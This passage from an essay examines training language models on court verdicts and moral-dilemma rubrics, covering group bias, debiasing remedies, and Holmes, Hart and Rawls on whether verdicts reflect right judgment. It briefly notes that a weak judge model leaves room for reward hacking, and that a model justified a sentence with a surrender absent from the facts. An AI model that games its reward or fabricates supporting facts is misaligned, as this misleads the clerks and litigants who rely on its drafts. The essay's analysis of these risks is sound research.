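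To look for effects outside law, researchers could ask both versions how long a school should suspend a pupil for fighting, or whether a shop should dismiss an employee who took food. Training changes parameters that the model also uses for everyday questions, so severity might carry over. But training cases for a model like JPO's share a fixed layout, and the model might be severe only on questions in that layout. Asking the same questions in ordinary language and in the style of a judgment would distinguish these possibilities.

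### Remedies and their costs

Deleting group membership from the text often fails to solve this problem because other details reveal it. If a defendant's job and home town identify the group correctly 80% of the time, courts convict 53% of defendants who appear to belong to the second group and 47% of those who appear to belong to the first. The best policy still decides by apparent group, so it convicts 80% of the real second group and 20% of the first. Some details also have to stay because the law depends on them, such as the age of a defendant who may be too young for criminal responsibility.

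Wang and colleagues tried to remove regional information from the model instead. They trained its text encoder to confuse a second network that was trying to identify the region. With BERT, a standard language model, disagreement about theft fell from 0.305 to 0.175, but the average error rose from 5.5 to 7.8 months. Part of that cost is unavoidable if courts in different regions punish the same conduct differently, because a model that treats the regions alike can't match them all. An outcome reward would count this even-handedness as error. (Sharing one ordinary encoder across regions reduced disagreement to 0.194 and also slightly improved accuracy.)

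Another approach is to copy each case, change the defendant's group and keep the verdict. Both groups then have a 50% conviction rate in the training data, so the policy gains nothing by using group membership. But if the policy can detect edited cases, it can infer the defendant's original group and use that. The copies also preserve any severity that the courts apply to everyone.

Zhang and colleagues changed the verdict as well as the facts to supply the missing acquittals. For example, a language model reduced the amount of timber in an illegal logging case from more than 10 cubic metres, the threshold for the crime, to 3. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on these artificial cases. It convicted the defendants in 82.93% of real cases that had ended in acquittal. They believe it had learned to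 recognise artificial signs of innocence, but the real cases came from South Korea, so differences in law and writing style may also have contributed.

Reweighting avoids editing the text. In the 45/55 example, researchers could count each conviction in the first group 1.11 times and each acquittal 0.91 times, then swap the weights in the second group, so that both groups would have a weighted conviction rate of 50%. They would have to apply the weights to the advantages, because GRPO would cancel weights applied to the rewards.

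It is hard to know what the rates should be. If the second group had more previous convictions and the description left them out, part of the sentencing gap might be justified. A single correction for the whole dataset wouldn't work, because court data would need separate estimates for different groups, regions and offences. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about answer checkers whose error rates differ by language. Reweighting also can't restore an outcome with no examples, such as acquittal in CAIL2018.

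Jeong and Lee give the model a second role, as a defence lawyer who challenges each step towards a conviction, without changing its training. In one test on cases adapted from CAIL2018, this reduced wrongful convictions from 53% to 11% of innocent defendants, but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34% of guilty ones. There are reasons in criminal law to prefer wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, but a reward based only on whether the model matches the court penalises both equally.

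## What a verdict can and cannot teach about right judgment

A reward for matching verdicts trains a model to predict court decisions. Whether it also trains the model to judge well depends on what a verdict is evidence of, which legal philosophers have long disagreed about. Their arguments also matter outside law, because researchers have begun to train models on moral dilemmas, using answers or criteria that philosophers and other models have written.

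### Law as a prediction

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), comes closest to treating law as something a verdict reward could teach completely. He argues that people pay lawyers to tell them when courts are likely to take their money or put them in prison. To separate law from morality, he imagines a bad man who cares only about consequences, not principles, and so wants to know what the Massachusetts courts will do. Holmes defines law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture for the essay's centenary, calls this his prediction theory of law.

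On this definition, a policy that predicted every verdict would have nothing left to learn about the law. But Holmes was describing law for people who advise clients, and in the same essay he gives good reasons not to treat verdicts as right answers. He writes that courts enforce wrong statutes and that people disagree about which ones are wrong. He also rejects the idea that when judges disagree, one side must have made a logical mistake, because the logic of a decision rests on a judgment about which social interests matter more.

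Holmes gives the example of a worker injured on the job. Judges at the time told juries that an employer owed nothing unless he had been negligent, yet juries generally found for the worker if the judge let them decide the case. A dataset would therefore record different outcomes for similar injuries, depending on whether the judge or the jury decided the case. Holmes also found it revolting to keep a rule only because it dated from the time of Henry IV. A reward based only on outcomes gives a model no better reason to follow a rule than that courts have applied it in the past.

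### The judge and the scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the prediction theory describes law from the outside. An observer may treat the rule against theft as a sign that courts will probably punish thieves. A judge sentencing a thief treats the rule as a reason to punish him. She can't settle the case by predicting her own decision, because there is nothing to predict until she has some other ground for deciding. A policy trained to match verdicts learns to predict decisions as the observer does, even if its reasoning trace reads like a judge's.

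Hart also explains how a decision can be final without being right. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's ruling settles the score even if it is mistaken. But the scorer is still bound by the scoring rule, so players can sensibly complain that a ruling was wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he doesn't deny that judges have discretion, and that he even describes courts as producing rules where the existing ones run out. He denies only that this turns law into a game of scorer's discretion.

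An outcome-only reward turns legal judgment into a game of scorer's discretion, in which the only rule is whatever the scorer decides. A prediction that matches the recorded decision earns full reward, whatever the law required. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. For most of the years in between, a model trained on verdicts would have earned more reward by upholding segregation than by rejecting it. Many lawyers now say that *Plessy* was wrong on the day the court decided it, but that claim makes no sense in a game of scorer's discretion.

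Kristan argues in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* that Hart's distinction leads to the contradiction that it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. An official who enforces a mistaken final judgment might be an example. If Kristan is right, the highest courts' decisions may be safer as labels, because it would be harder to say that they fell short of a separate legal standard. This wouldn't help much with datasets such as LEGIT, whose judgments come from lower courts that higher courts can reverse, and it wouldn't make any decision morally right.

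### What a trial is for

John Rawls's distinction between perfect and imperfect procedural justice, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also describes this gap. Procedural justice is perfect when there is a standard of fairness and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, two people will get equal shares of a cake if the one who cuts it takes the last piece. Rawls calls a criminal trial imperfect procedural justice because it should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence, but no set of rules can guarantee this result, even if everyone follows them carefully.

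A good checker can confirm that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but a program that checks answers against verdicts can confirm only that they match the result of a trial, which can be wrong.

Trials also have aims besides accuracy. Suppose 100 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty given the evidence, and the courts acquit them all because the law requires stronger proof. About 80 guilty people go free, yet every acquittal is legally correct. A model trained on these verdicts could learn something about the burden of proof, but it would be a poor guide to who committed the crimes.

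Rawls uses the term pure procedural justice for situations with no independent standard for the right outcome. If people gamble fairly and willingly, for example, any resulting distribution of money is fair. Part of sentencing arguably works this way. When the law allows anything from 10 to 14 months and the facts don't settle the matter, 12 months may be the right sentence mainly because a judge with the authority to decide heard both sides and chose it. A model can predict that number, but its prediction doesn't justify the sentence as the hearing did.

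### What verdicts have in their favour

To reward normative judgment, someone has to decide which answers are good, and courts have advantages in doing this. They usually work in public. The parties can present evidence and answer each other, the judge normally has to give reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. A developer who trains on verdicts takes the standard from an institution that many people have had a chance to challenge, instead of writing it alone.

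Some of these advantages disappear when researchers turn a judgment into a label. The label leaves out the reasons and may not show whether a higher court later changed the decision, though linking each case to its appeal would help with the second problem. Developers also bring in their own preferences when they decide which cases to drop or how much credit a near miss deserves, but they have less freedom than someone who writes an answer key from scratch.

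In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) object to research that treats judges as devices for turning inputs into decisions, much as a forecaster might predict a storm's path from data on thousands of past storms. Accountability is central to their critique. Unlike a storm, a judge has to explain important decisions, and people can question or rebuke a judge who discriminates.

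Pasquale and Cashwell also quote Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, who defended opaque sentencing software with the common reply that a judge's head is a black box too. Some legal realists would agree, because they regard the reasons in a judgment as cover for the judge's politics or prejudices. But this view doesn't help the case for verdict rewards. An outcome-only reward discards the most instructive part of the judgment if the stated reasons are real, and trains the model on the judge's politics or prejudices if they are a cover.

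### Rewards for moral reasoning

The alternatives also have problems. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made out of kindness, or whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. In place of an answer key, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma, with weights from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each set, and a language model checks which criteria a reasoning trace meets.

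In tests of 14 models, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) The models' scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics or programming. This may mean that skills learned from ordinary verifiable rewards don't carry over to moral questions, though 14 models are too few to be sure.

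Low scores could also be a fault of the test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines this possibility by having models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers did. A judge then checks whether each of the philosophers' points appears among the models' criteria. This comparison is fairer, but it still takes the philosophers' list as the standard.

The MoReBench researchers wanted the criteria to be neutral between the two actions in each dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. However, this test would miss a serious bias. Suppose every rubric gave 0.70 to arguments for one action and 0.38 to arguments for the other. Since the researchers assigned conclusions at random, both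 groups would still average about 0.54. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would be more informative.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned the MoReBench criteria into a training reward:

reward = share of the positive weight earned − share of the negative weight triggered

The paper trains a judge model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5's grading, because calling GPT-5 to grade every rollout would have cost too much. It then compares several training methods on two models. The dilemmas in the table are the ordinary ones, while the theory questions ask the model to reason within a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

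| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Llama3.1-8B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theory | Llama3.1-8B, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues expected FlowRL to do best on moral questions, which seem to allow several good answers, because it is designed to keep a variety of good responses. DAPO, which maximises the reward, beat it every time. They also mapped high-scoring responses by meaning in six cases and found that the moral ones were more alike than the mathematical ones. They conclude that training on moral questions doesn't necessarily need methods that preserve diversity.

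The rubrics may explain this result better than the nature of morality does. If every good answer has to mention the same 20 or so points, good answers will look alike, even when they recommend opposite actions. The small judge is another weakness. Its judgments matched GPT-5's 87.07% of the time on the dilemmas but only 69.21% of the time on the theory questions, which left more room for reward hacking on the theory questions, where the models scored highest.

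A developer's choice of reward formula can also change what the experts intended. An average rubric has about two negative criteria. If they have equal weight, the researchers' formula for combining the philosophers' weights deducts 0.5 from a response that triggers one of them, as much as the response can earn from half of all the positive weight.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write an answer key for 680 moral dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude reasoned about each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who asks about duties and prohibitions) and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. An and Du then used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to follow one theory at a time, rewarding it for choosing the same action as Claude had under that theory and for reasoning in the theory's style.

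On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The score compares a model's agreement with the three theories, and a setting called the temperature determines how much it exaggerates the differences, so these increases are not gains in accuracy. A model that agreed with the utilitarian key 90% of the time and with each of the others 60% of the time would score 0.40 for utilitarianism at a temperature of 1, but 0.91 at a temperature of 0.1.

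The deontological key favours the first of the two actions in 74.7% of the test dilemmas, so a policy could do fairly well by always choosing the first, unless the program shuffles the order. The key came from Claude Sonnet 4, so even perfect agreement would show only that the trained model applies each theory the way Claude Sonnet 4 does.

Court decisions draw on far more people than these projects do, and they settle real disputes. More than half of MoReBench's experts came from the United States and another 17% from the United Kingdom. A written dilemma also has no parties who can object that the description leaves something out. But MoReBench can give a high score to a well-argued minority view, which a reward based on verdicts can't do.

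### Unjust laws, power and reasons

The most serious objection to using verdicts as rewards is that a model is rewarded as much for matching an unjust ruling as for matching a just one. Training tolerates a fair number of mistakes in an answer key, so courts' occasional misapplications of the law may not matter much. Unjust laws are a harder problem because judges who apply them correctly will all reach the same unjust result. For example, adding more cases from the decades after *Plessy* would have trained a model to uphold segregation more consistently.

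A verdict reward also can't separate the legal merits of a case from the power of the parties. Suppose landlords and tenants have equally strong cases, but landlords win more often because they can afford better lawyers. The reward then favours predicting that the landlord will win every one of those cases. It can widen a gap between groups of defendants in the same way.

Pasquale and Cashwell accept that researchers can use a model that accurately predicts verdicts to uncover bias in the courts. But the same researchers may sell the model to lawyers, who may then turn away people with good claims because judges are biased against them. Those claims never reach a court, so no new verdict can correct the prediction.

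People also accept rulings they dislike partly because the court heard them and explained its decision. An outcome-only reward does not measure either, and it can reinforce cues that no court could give as reasons. Pasquale and Cashwell found an example in Aletras and colleagues' study of the European Court of Human Rights. For Article 8, which protects private and family life, the most predictive group of words included "son" and "russian". If the court used such a model to decide which applications to hear first, it might favour sons over daughters, or Russians over Poles.

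That model counted words and short phrases, and Pasquale and Cashwell criticise it for ignoring meaning. This criticism is weaker against a language model that can discuss Article 8 at length. But an outcome-only reward gives no credit for that discussion, so their point about reasons still applies.

Rewarding the reasons is a partial solution, and it also helped LEGIT's model predict more orders correctly. However, LEGIT's reward counts an issue as correct only if the model decides it the way the court did. A good dissent, such as Justice John Marshall Harlan's lone dissent in *Plessy*, would therefore score lower than one line agreeing with the majority. In a case with four issues, a response that discusses all four, agrees with the court on three and reaches the opposite order scores 4.25 out of 10: 0 for the order, 2 for covering the issues and 2.25 for deciding three of them as the court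 did. A response that states the court's order and discusses nothing scores 5.

### Easy to check, easy to judge

Lee and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by keeping only orders that follow from the law. They chose from civil and administrative cases, which make up 69.4% of court cases in Korea. But their filter removes the cases that depend on a judge's discretion, where people most need good judgment and where a program is least able to check the result.

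Decisions in such cases can still be right or wrong. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a 1956 essay in which Hart places discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a fixed rule. A judge who uses discretion well still reasons, and does so within limits. On this view, one 12-month sentence can be better justified than another, even though no calculation makes 12 the correct number. Allowing a 10% margin around the court's sentence doesn't help to tell the two apart, because it only widens the range of accepted numbers and doesn't test the justification.

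MoReBench and MoralReason, by contrast, use dilemmas chosen because they are hard to decide. To make these checkable, MoReBench tests whether the reasoning contains the right considerations, and MoralReason asks the model what a given theory recommends. Neither reward depends on whether the model has found the right thing to do. In MoralReason, the hardest part is choosing between the theories, which the developer does before training starts.

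MoReBench's check is also less reliable than comparing two article numbers. In the category where its judge model did worst, the model had an F score of about 76 out of 100 against a human expert's grading. Human experts agreed with each other well, but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Training on the easy questions may still be useful, because skills such as finding the relevant issues may carry over to harder ones. Law students also start with clear cases. Researchers could test this by training a model on LEGIT's filtered cases and having experienced judges compare its reasoning on the excluded cases before and after training.

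### Forecasting, drafting and deciding

How much these objections matter depends on what people use the model for. A worker thinking of suing needs to know how the tribunal will probably rule, even if the ruling will probably be unfair. This is the bad man's question, and a model trained on verdicts is suited to answering it, since a forecast only needs to predict the ruling correctly, even if the ruling is unjust.

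High accuracy on published judgments is weak evidence that the worker would get good advice. Watson and colleagues distinguish this kind of prediction from true forecasting. Pasquale and Cashwell also expect richer litigants to benefit most from forecasts. They want all parties to have access to important forecasting tools, and they want anyone who uses one during a case to disclose it to the judge and the other side.

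They are especially wary of courts using forecasts to decide which cases to hear first. Even this seemingly administrative use of a forecast can leave a person whose application goes to the back of the queue waiting years for a remedy.

For drafting, the reasons matter much more. A judge or clerk working from a draft needs it to cover the disputed issues and get the facts right, and an outcome-only reward gives no direct credit for either. Human review makes a wrong prediction less dangerous if the reviewer can see where the draft is weak. In the drainage-pipe case, the model justified a plausible sentence with a surrender that isn't in the facts, and a busy clerk could easily miss the error.

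Training on verdicts makes a model more likely to reach the conclusion that courts usually reach, but a lawyer whose client would normally lose needs the best argument against that conclusion. The lawyers who challenged school segregation in *Brown*, for example, needed to argue against *Plessy* while it was still the law.

If a model decides cases, all the objections apply at once. The people affected have a right to a decision on the merits of their own case, which a prediction based on how courts treated similar people doesn't give them. Hart's point about prediction also becomes a practical problem, because once courts follow the model's predictions, those predictions become the verdicts used to train the next model. After several rounds, the model is largely predicting earlier versions of itself, and courts find it harder to abandon a bad rule.

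The objections are weakest where the law fully determines the answer, as with severance pay when nobody disputes the facts. A model might reasonably decide such cases if either party could ask a judge to check the result. But training a model on these cases doesn't require verdicts.
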